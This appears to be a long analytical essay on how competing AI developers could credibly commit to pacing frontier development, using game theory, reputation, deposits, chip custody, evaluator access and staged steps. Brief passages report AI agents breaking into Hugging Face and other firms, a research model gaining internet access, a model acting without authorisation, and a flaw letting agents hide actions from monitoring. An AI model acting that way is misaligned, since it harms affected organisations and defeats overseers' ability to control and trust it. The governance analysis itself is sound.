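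The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, graded the original sixteen companies on whether they had kept the promise by the deadline of 10 February 2025. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* reports that no company scored above B− and six got an F. Most had not done everything they promised, including Mistral AI, Meta and Musk's xAI. The grades are one group's judgement, but anyone can check whether a company has published a policy.

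Reputation probably explains why many companies wrote policies, because the commitments were voluntary. It did much less to improve the quality of the policies. Few of the customers or investors whose money mattered are likely to know a company's grade, so the chance of discovery in Nowak and Sigmund's condition was low for them. Breaking a promise evidently did not stop Meta and Musk's company from competing with the leaders, since both were still doing so almost two years later.

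### Promises with a way out

Developers can also protect their reputation by promising less. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and it would have to announce the adjustment publicly.

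Competition best explains this clause, since strict safeguards put a company at a greater disadvantage when a rival does without them. The public announcement puts some of OpenAI's reputation at stake, but one careless rival could give the company a reason to relax its rules. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

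In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model partly supports this argument, because a leader that slows down alone can lose its lead without preventing the later race. But a pledge to pause is most valuable when rivals are close, and the new condition cancels the pledge in that case. Neither law nor security required the change, so the most likely motive is again to avoid falling behind. Anthropic withdrew the pledge openly, but a rival that had relied on it would be no better off than if Anthropic had broken it.

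Anthropic now publishes safety goals with target dates. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goals it has completed or significantly changed. In February, the company set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards on biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it offers rewards for doing so. Anthropic reported that it had achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early. The archive makes it harder for the company to drop a goal unnoticed, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this one.

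thezvi also points out that Anthropic wrote a separate safety framework to comply with SB 53, a Californian AI law, and kept its own policy alongside it. He takes this as evidence that a company may submit one document for the law and follow another in practice.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A series of pauses followed.

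| When | What the developer did | What came before | Likeliest main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI stopped risky research runs, then paused some training for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face | Security |
| August | Anthropic reported pausing some higher-risk training for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations | Security |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models | A research model gained internet access | Security |
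| 28 September | OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Staff raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Security, liability and reputation with customers |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic delayed training its next model | No incident | Protection of the model's weights, and perhaps reputation |

The August pause is the closest example of a developer keeping a promise under pressure. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the pause followed the attack and early evidence that OpenAI's next model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's own framework. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and reported that its stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

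Security explains the pause's timing well, because OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its systems and then resumed work. But OpenAI could not have kept the attack quiet. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI admitted responsibility. An attack on another company also exposes a developer to legal claims, so reputation and legal risk gave OpenAI further reasons to act.

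The September pause was shorter. OpenAI said the whole pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The company had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training without internet access.

On 22 October, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders therefore had better evidence of the weaknesses than of the repairs.

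OpenAI probably lost some sales by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. But a model that acts without permission can harm customers, so an ordinary company worried about lawsuits and its reputation might have done the same. Any loss was also brief, since GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market by mid-November.

Reputation can also encourage secrecy, because a developer with a good name has more reason both to avoid accidents and to hide them. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

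### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and that Amodei may extend it if he is dissatisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

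*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for the pause. He wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend. He denied that any incident had prompted the pause. He considered six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it.

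The real sacrifice is smaller, because the company's smaller-scale research continues and will make up part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models and moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees due to follow. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

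Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. Its writer still believes Anthropic moved something, because the prospectus filed on 26 October already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. That belief rests on securities law rather than on Anthropic's reputation.

He is less impressed by the length of the delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Six weeks is a modest sacrifice compared with that. Anthropic's shares also rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, 11 days after they began trading. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors liked the delay, but they clearly did not punish it severely.

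Anthropic would benefit from protecting its weights better even if nobody admired it for doing so, because they are its most valuable asset and could be stolen. The 14-day wait and the transfer of staff are harder to explain this way. They could reflect a wish to impress employees and governments, sincere concern about the danger, or both. A selfish developer that valued its reputation could accept a two-week wait, so the rule should not raise anyone's confidence very much.

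Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to have embedded evaluators with employee-like access. thezvi welcomes the access they have given but reports that it falls short of that standard, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. Amodei does not rely on reputation to make the rest of the industry show restraint, and wants Congress to require the main safety measures.

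### The biologists who waited

Biologists once kept a voluntary pause without a law to enforce it. In July 1974, a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that new bacteria might resist antibiotics or carry genes from tumour viruses. Researchers held off until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the moratorium with safety precautions for most of the work.

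Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits the conference with helping stop research from getting ahead of scientists' understanding of the risks. According to the article, AI companies probably can't repeat this, because commercial rivals rarely hold back. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Commercial developers do sometimes hold back, as in the pauses of 2026, but most of those pauses followed an accident and lasted only weeks.

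A biologist who broke the moratorium would have found it hard to profit without being caught, because scientists gain credit for an experiment by publishing it. An AI developer, however, can profit from a model long before anyone else knows about it.

The biologists' audience was also better placed to punish a breach. Most of the people who would have read about a forbidden experiment also reviewed papers, recommended grants and hired staff. Few had a financial reason to forgive a breach, since the industry hardly existed. Genentech, one of the first companies built on the technique, was not founded until 1976.

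Laboratories also gave up little by observing the moratorium, which lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments and led to a conference that could lift it. Above all, no single experiment could have given a laboratory a decisive lead. The first laboratory to break the moratorium might have published a famous paper, but it would still have needed journals, grants and colleagues the following year.

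## Which commitments can bind before the irreversible move?

Unlike the biologists of 1974, a developer close to a decisive lead may expect to need nobody once it has that lead, so any restraint on it has to be in place before then. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that players can commit themselves by removing some of their own later options or attaching a penalty to them. The other side has to see this in time to act on it. An army that burns the bridge behind it makes its threat to stand and fight believable, but only if the enemy knows the bridge is gone.

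Schelling observed that companies benefit from the "right" to be sued, because few people would lend to a borrower they could not take to court. Likewise, a developer that wants rivals to rely on its promise of restraint has to give someone the power to enforce that promise.

A commitment can bind before the irreversible move only if someone can enforce it, the penalty comes before that move, and a developer with a decisive lead couldn't ignore it. Legal liability for a global disaster comes too late, and a developer with a decisive lead could ignore damage to its reputation.

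### A pledge that waits for five signatures

A conditional commitment is a promise that takes effect only if named others make or keep the same promise. Suppose five developers are racing, and each would be better off by 10 if all five paced. A developer that paced while any other raced would be worse off by 6. If it announced on its own that it would pace, it would need to be at least 37.5% sure that all four rivals would follow to avoid an expected loss. That means being about 78% sure of each, assuming they decide independently.

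An assurance contract removes the danger of going first. Each developer signs a pledge that takes effect only when all five have signed. If one refuses, the others keep racing and have lost only the cost of signing, say 0.1 in legal fees. *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (Alexander Tabarrok, 1998) proposed a version in which the organiser pays those who signed if too few sign. The last row of the table assumes a payment of 1.

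| Type of pledge | All four rivals join | At least one refuses | How sure a developer must be of each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | +10 | −6 | 78% |
| Starts when all five have signed | +9.9 | −0.1 | 32% |
| The same, with a payment if it fails | +9.9 | +0.9 | Any level is enough |

Requiring all five signatures stops a developer from staying out and exploiting the others' restraint, because the agreement fails without that developer's signature. But it also gives every developer a veto. If each independently has a 90% chance of signing, all five sign only 59% of the time. Requiring only four signatures would raise that to 92%, but a fifth developer that didn't sign could then race against four that had slowed down.

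In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed the pledge, arguing that one rival never would. That is a fair objection to an all-or-nothing condition, although a public list of signatories would at least show who was refusing.

The contract also cannot keep the developers pacing once it is in force. If a developer could gain 25 by racing while the other four paced, it would sign and then breach. An assurance contract is therefore enough for a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also needs a penalty for breach.

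### Money and chips in someone else's hands

A deposit can provide that penalty. When the fifth developer signs, each developer pays a sum to a third party and forfeits it if an inspector finds a breach. In the example, a breach gains 15, so a deposit of about 17 is enough if the inspector catches 90% of breaches. If a breach also has a 20% chance of bringing a decisive lead worth another 100, the deposit has to be about 39, or about 49 if a developer with that lead could force the third party to return the money.

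Because the developer has already handed over the money, nobody has to collect it from an offender who may by then be too powerful to sue. Tan's proposed deposit for uncertified deployments has the same advantage. But a company that expects to dominate the world economy may not care much about losing money.

A developer considering a breach would care more about computing capacity, which it needs for the breach itself. Suppose a decisive training run would take three months on all of a developer's chips, and a third party controls the power supply to 60% of them. If the third party cut that power, the run would take seven and a half months on the remaining chips, assuming its length depends only on the number of chips. Rivals would gain four and a half months to notice and respond.

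This device comes closest to passing the whole test, because the custodian can act during the run and the developer cannot easily do without the chips. It would be weaker if a developer had hidden chips or a more efficient training method, or if a government that wanted its own developer to win could pressure the custodian. The developers would also have to trust the custodian with a switch that could cripple any of them.

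### A share in the rival's success

Developers could also reduce the temptation to race by agreeing to share the winner's profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits that are extraordinarily large relative to the world economy. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely expects to give up little by signing early.

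How much the winner must give away to change the game depends heavily on who receives it. The one-time race in the first payoff table was a prisoner's dilemma, but it would become a stag hunt if the winner had to give the loser 27 of its 100 points. If the points went to the public instead, and the loser placed no value on that, the winner would have to give away about 69 for the same effect.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such a promise to a model of an AI race. They found that firms benefit from joining under a wide range of conditions and join more often when the competition is more dangerous. However, firms must believe the winner would pay. A court would have to enforce the clause after the race, against a company that might be able to defy it.

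Exchanging shares before the race ends is somewhat safer, because the loser already owns part of the winner. Developers also buy shares in each other for ordinary commercial reasons. *The New York Times* reported in March 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights. This stake gives Google a reason to mind less if Anthropic wins, but it gives Anthropic no share in Google's success. Even if both companies held shares in each other, the loser might not benefit, because a winner that could defy a court could also refuse to pay dividends.

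### Helping the leader

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made the more drastic promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a project that is ahead and help it instead is sensible, because a leader that nobody is chasing has time to work on safety. But OpenAI would judge whether the other project deserved help and how close it was, and would settle the details case by case. No outsider could enforce the promise, and the charter set no penalty for breaking it. The clause also applies only when OpenAI is behind, so it would not limit OpenAI if it had a decisive lead.

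A completed merger is a firmer commitment, since the former rivals no longer have separate teams that could race each other. They have to merge while both still want to, because a developer that is sure of winning has little reason to share control.

### Pausing when a test says so

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a commitment based on tests for dangerous capabilities. If a developer's model fails, the developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, who also pause related work. The developers then analyse the capability, put safeguards in place and resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

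The scheme comes in four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another to pause, hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any member's model fails, or be required by law to do so. Only the last three give anyone outside the company a formal means of enforcement. Alaga and Schuett consider competition law a serious obstacle, since rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products.

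The pause can begin before anyone releases or relies on the dangerous model. An agreed test also gives developers a known threshold, and in the climate experiments groups cooperated far better when they knew exactly what they had to do. The danger might still begin at a different point from the agreed threshold. And because a failed test stops the developer's own work, the developer has a reason not to test thoroughly. A shared auditor that chose the tests would reduce this problem, but the auditor would also need some power to stop a developer that ignored the result.

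### When companies choose to bind themselves

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han et al., 2022) models what happens when companies can choose whether to accept binding rules. It starts from the idealised race in which unsafe development is faster but risks a setback. Companies can join an agreement to develop safely or stay out without penalty. Those that join and then break the agreement face sanctions from the other companies or from an institution.

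In a simple version, suppose that unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, and that companies in the agreement develop safely against one another but unsafely against outsiders. Two members then each earn 0.5 per round, while each company in any other pair earns 0.75 times the chance of avoiding a setback. Joining should therefore spread once the risk of a setback exceeds 33%, because members then earn more than outsiders. Without the agreement, safe development spreads only above 78%, so the option to commit should make companies develop safely between 33% and 78%, where they would otherwise race even though they would earn more by being safe.

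Below 33%, nobody gains by joining, and fast development continues. Han and colleagues count this as an advantage over punishing all risky development, which can suppress useful innovation when the risk is low. In that judgement, they leave out harm to people other than the companies and their customers.

The prediction also depends on the sanctions. At a risk of 50%, a company that joined and then secretly developed unsafely would earn 0.75 instead of 0.5. A sanction that slowed it by more than a third would make it lose the race, so it would no longer benefit from cheating. In a real race, the other members would need some way to slow a cheating company before it won, such as custody of its chips. The model shows that companies may willingly accept such an arrangement, but it assumes that the sanctions can be imposed.

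### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagreed about how to build or use the tools. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form they should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

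OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, according to Business Standard. Neither they nor the employees accepted any obligation by doing so, and the statement proposed no specific mechanism.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. Such knowledge could prevent a race between developers who each wrongly believe that the other sees little danger. Schulman also wanted developers to start designing mechanisms before the government got involved.

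### Agreement in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do if it were more capable. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability.

Amodei proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. He wrote that some coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons, but the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying companies should work together on voluntary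 standards in the meantime.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would admit them too. He also said OpenAI did not have to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law. Musk replied only "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly distinguishes from support for any specific policy. Neither these replies nor Hassabis's support committed a developer to a maximum speed or a penalty for exceeding one.

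The companies went further on 30 November, when Anthropic introduced its 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that 14 days is hopelessly short. If the industry were six model generations away from the capabilities he fears, the waits would add 84 days in total, compared with 12 to 18 months under the proposed law. The gap roughly measures how much more restraint Anthropic says it would accept if its rivals had to match it.

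OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on superintelligence. In it, Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to promise the same. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds for these limits partly on perplexity, a text-prediction score that OpenAI already publishes for its own models. Such a threshold could become the trigger for a coordinated pause, but OpenAI has not proposed a number, and Altman called the limits "a high-level idea".

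| Promise in 2026 | Condition | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic would slow down | Every rival does the same | Nobody |
| Anthropic and OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators | None | Nobody, though evaluators can report what they are refused |
| Anthropic would wait 14 days before using new models to improve later ones | None, but it calls this an experiment | Anthropic |
| OpenAI would never build superintelligence at the cost of human control | None | OpenAI |

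OpenAI also complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A conditional commitment would address this, but the developers would first have to say what they would do if everyone else joined. thezvi wants Amodei to say what he would do if everyone else agreed to an indefinite pause. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. It is unclear from this whether he would still object if those states stopped too.

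### Evaluators on the developers' terms

Embedded evaluators are the part of the September exchange that has produced signed agreements. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

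The agreement with METR is stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

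METR has already used its freedom to publish. In November, it reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. But Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that their access falls far short of what Altman promised. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's initial engagement is six weeks. METR is examining one large training run, less than it had proposed. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of the four is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules.

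Under the publishing terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that this structure would make it easy for the company to hide what it wanted.

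These arrangements can only help detect a breach sooner. An evaluator can publish a warning, possibly before an irreversible move, but the published terms don't give it the power to stop a training run. A developer could also wait for a six-week or four-month engagement to end before acting. The White House accord that the leading American developers signed in September is also voluntary, so it doesn't provide the power to stop a run either.

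### The charge of self-interest

Some critics think calls for restraint mainly serve the companies making them. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's warnings repeatedly came within days of a product launch or a step towards selling shares, though its writer admits he cannot prove anyone planned this. He argues that evaluators, government tests and waiting periods burden a challenger more than a company fresh from an $81 billion share offering. He also contrasts Amodei's public proposals with a weaker draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had promoted in Congress.

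Amodei's plan partly addresses this charge. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the rules would cover only companies with models at or near the frontier. That would exempt small firms, but not a challenger that has nearly caught up. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. OpenAI postponed its own share sale while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News. The delay is some evidence against the theory that safety warnings are a way of selling shares, although OpenAI may have had other reasons for it.

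A developer's motives would matter little if it had handed over a large deposit or control of the power supply to its chips. In Schelling's example, the borrower does not have to be honest because the lender can go to court. But developers mostly enforce the promises of 2026 themselves, so their motives matter a great deal. Amodei concedes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Tech Trenches replies that this exactly describes the 14-day wait.

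## Can one large irreversible step be split into small ones?

When developers enforce their own promises, a developer that relies on a rival's promise risks everything it gives up in return. Trading concessions in small steps lowers that risk, because neither side loses much if the other stops. It is less clear that small steps help against a move that could end the contest.

### Scrapping boats and buying the harbour

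Suppose the two skippers on the lake each own ten boats and agree to scrap five. Scrapping a boat is irreversible cooperation, so a skipper who scraps five first can't get them back if the other keeps all ten. Developers would face the same problem if they agreed to destroy chips or share a safety technique.

Buying the only harbour is an irreversible breach, as gaining a decisive lead would be, because the victim can no longer retaliate.

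Splitting an irreversible step into instalments limits how much whoever cooperates first can lose. If two skippers each scrap one boat at a time, neither can lose more than one boat to a cheat. But instalments offer little protection against an irreversible breach that leaves the other side unable to punish it, such as one skipper buying the whole harbour in an afternoon.

### A million dollars for the Red Cross

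Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each would be tempted to cheat once the other had paid, and the expectation of cheating may prevent any agreement. If they divide the million into a series of small payments, each can test the other by risking only a small amount, and stop as soon as the other does. The payments still to come give each party a reason to keep paying, as a future relationship would, so the parties need no further dealings after the last payment.

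Threats can also be divided. A donor country that threatens to end all aid over any misuse of funds may not be believed, because ending it would hurt both sides. Schelling suggests cutting aid a little for each small misuse. For harmful acts that happen all at once, he suggests penalising the preparations, so that a man who means to kick a dog faces a modest penalty for each step he takes towards the dog. This gradual approach works only if both the act and the punishment can be divided.

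### Five steps of twenty

Suppose two developers each own chips worth 100 to them, and each would gain 130 if the other destroyed its chips. If both destroy their chips, each is 30 better off. But a developer that keeps its chips while its rival complies gains 130. Cheating therefore brings an immediate extra 100, more than the 30 that cooperation is worth, so both developers cheat.

Now suppose they destroy a fifth of the original chips at a time and stop for good if either cheats. Cheating on a step gains only 20, and each completed step is worth 6. The table, which ignores discounting, compares these equal steps with a version in which each step destroys a fifth of the remaining chips.

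| Step | Equal steps: gain from cheating | Equal steps: value of later steps | Shrinking steps: gain from cheating | Shrinking steps: value of later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 19.2 |
| 3 | 20 | 12 | 12.8 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 | 10.2 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 8.2 | 9.8 |

With equal steps, a developer gains by cheating from the second step on. A developer that expects its rival to cheat at the second step has no later cooperation to protect at the first, so a bargain with a known end breaks down from the start.

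Having no fixed last step would solve this. If there were always a five-in-six chance of another step, the later steps would be worth 30 on average, more than the 20 from cheating. But a stock of chips eventually runs out, so this solution is better suited to arrangements that continue with every new model, such as limits on training.

Making each step smaller than the last can make a bargain over a fixed stock work, because the chips still to be destroyed are always worth more than the gain from cheating. After ten steps the developers would have destroyed 89% of their chips, though they would never quite finish. The steps would also have to come quickly, less than seven weeks apart at the 30% annual discount rate from the pacing example.

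Real developers can take only a finite number of steps, so cooperation could again fail at the last step and therefore at every earlier one. *Split it up to Create Incentives* (Martin and Schlag, 2020) shows that a finite sequence can work if the players ignore very small gains. In the chip example, if a developer ignored any advantage of 1 or less, 14 steps shrinking from about 23 to 1 would be enough to destroy all the chips.

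### Paying for a project in instalments

The same problems arise in joint projects when partners cannot recover what they have paid. *Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) models two partners who take turns paying until the project is finished. Each partner considers only whether the remaining cost is worth paying, so a past payment gives the payer no leverage over the other, and the partners may abandon a project that would have benefited both. They get an efficient result if they instead make pledges and pay only once the pledges cover the whole cost, much as an assurance contract takes effect only when enough developers have signed.

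In Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews's (2000) model, the partners pay at the same time and benefit as the money comes in. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, work out the best result for two partners when the project has no deadline and no completion bonus. Suppose each dollar paid by either partner is worth 60 cents to each of them. Neither would pay alone, but together they receive $1.20 in total benefit for each dollar. If the discount factor is 0.9, each can begin by paying about 26% of its share, and each later payment is about 74% of the one before. If the discount factor is 0.67 or less, neither partner pays anything.

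If this version has a deadline, nobody pays in the last period, so nobody pays in earlier periods either. A bonus for completing the project can prevent this. If the project needs one last payment of $10, the payer loses $4 by making it, so a bonus of more than $4 makes it worth paying.

### When cooperation can only grow

Lockwood and Thomas also study a more general game in which two players choose how much to cooperate in each period and can never reduce it. Each player's cooperation lowers its own payoff and raises its rival's. Irreversibility helps cooperation because neither player can go back on a past concession. But a player whose rival stops increasing its cooperation can't withdraw its own concessions either, so it can punish the rival only by refusing further increases.

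The players can't go straight to full cooperation, because neither would then have anything left to withhold. Any final increase, however small, fails for the same reason, so in equilibrium cooperation keeps rising towards a limit but never reaches it.

In one of their examples, a player's payoff is its rival's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own. The players do best together when both cooperate at a level of 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, the best path the players can sustain starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5 and then 0.56, and slowly approaches 0.8. If they could reverse their cooperation, the threat of returning to zero would sustain a level of 1 from the start.

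The limit is 0.8 because a player's increase lowers its own payoff now, while its reward, the rival's next increase, comes one period later. At a level of 0.8, an increase of 0.01 lowers the player's payoff by about 0.008. An equal increase by the rival next period is worth 0.01, or 0.008 after discounting, which only just offsets the loss. Above that level, each increase would have to be larger than the one before it, so the levels could never converge.

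Stopping short of full cooperation may lose the players little. If cooperation stops at 0.8, each player gets 0.48 a period, compared with 0.5 at full cooperation. The limit approaches 1 as the players become more patient.

The loss is much greater if most of the benefit comes only on completion. In another of the paper's examples, a player's benefit from its rival's cooperation doubles from 1 to 2 when the rival completes the last step, but the players never take that step. Even very patient players average close to 0.5 a period, compared with 1.5 if both finished. An agreement to eliminate hidden chips could fail this way if a developer could win with only a small share of its hidden chips left.

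Lockwood and Thomas find that a small amount of reversibility helps, because the victim can then punish a cheat by reducing its own cooperation. If the players are patient enough, they can even cooperate fully right away. Developers might therefore do better to seal chips in storage than to destroy them. However, the model doesn't include the possibility of a decisive lead. If a developer could win by recovering its chips first, storage would be more dangerous than destruction.

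### Starting small or finishing small

Rivals can also learn about each other from small steps. Schelling recommends minor bargains as practice for a major one, so that each side can show it understands the long-term value of good faith. This suggests starting small and raising the stakes, whereas the chip bargain started with its largest step.

Laboratory evidence suggests that practice on small steps does not guarantee cooperation on a large one. *One Step at a Time* (2020) reports that Andreoni and Samuelson found, in both theory and experiment, that players do best by starting small and raising the stakes in a second period. But cooperation in that high-stakes period was low. A selfish player risks little by being reliable while the stakes are small, so a good record on small steps is weak evidence of how that player will act on a large one.

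Developers that know little about each other could start with small steps, take larger ones once they have some confidence in each other, and return to smaller ones as the remaining cooperation loses value. They should be wary of any plan that leaves the largest concession until last.

### Smaller steps in AI development

Developers could agree that no new model may use more than twice the computing power of the previous one. A 32-fold increase would then take five generations. Suppose the whole increase has a 40% chance of bringing a decisive lead, just above the 37.5% at which cooperation failed in the repeated game. If the chance is the same at each of the five doublings, it is about 10% per doubling. In that game, a developer facing a 10% chance needed to be only 24% sure that its rival would cooperate.

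Splitting a large step works only if nobody can skip the small ones. In the chip bargain, a developer that cheats gains only one instalment, because its rival has destroyed only one instalment. But a developer that breaks a training limit can exceed it by as much as its chips allow. To keep the possible gain small, a third party would have to release computing power in instalments, or rivals would have to notice an oversized training run and respond before it finished.

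Repeated doubling also makes the steps larger as the danger grows. Developers could instead allow increases of 100%, 50%, 25% and so on, but then training would never exceed about 4.8 times its starting scale. That is close to a permanent ceiling, which would be much harder to negotiate.

Splitting one large step into small ones makes development safer only if somebody can check for problems between steps and stop in time. If the large step carries a 20% risk of disaster, five steps of equal risk carry about 4.4% each, and taking all five still carries 20%.

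Such a check could come before a new model helps to build its successor, even though that step may do no harm in itself. If each generation made research 1.5 times as fast, five generations would make it 7.6 times as fast. Checks would let evaluators and rivals deal with one 1.5-fold increase at a time, provided that they learned the results and could delay the next step. Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't give outsiders the power to delay it. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require wouldn't either, unless the law also gave somebody the right to refuse.

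Publishing a model's weights is harder to divide into small steps. A developer can first offer the model to approved users and then to all its customers, and can withdraw access at either stage if it discovers misuse. Publication is still a single step, because anyone with the weights has the whole model. Publishing a smaller or older model first would limit what becomes permanent, but Epoch's successful attacks on Firefox with a published model suggest that even this can do harm.

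A developer might also break an agreement gradually. Schelling points out that someone facing a large threat can advance in steps too small to trigger it. A training run 5% over the limit might go unpunished if the only penalty were ending the agreement. Rivals would be more likely to carry out a small penalty, such as deducting twice the excess from the developer's next allowance.

### Does capability grow in small steps?

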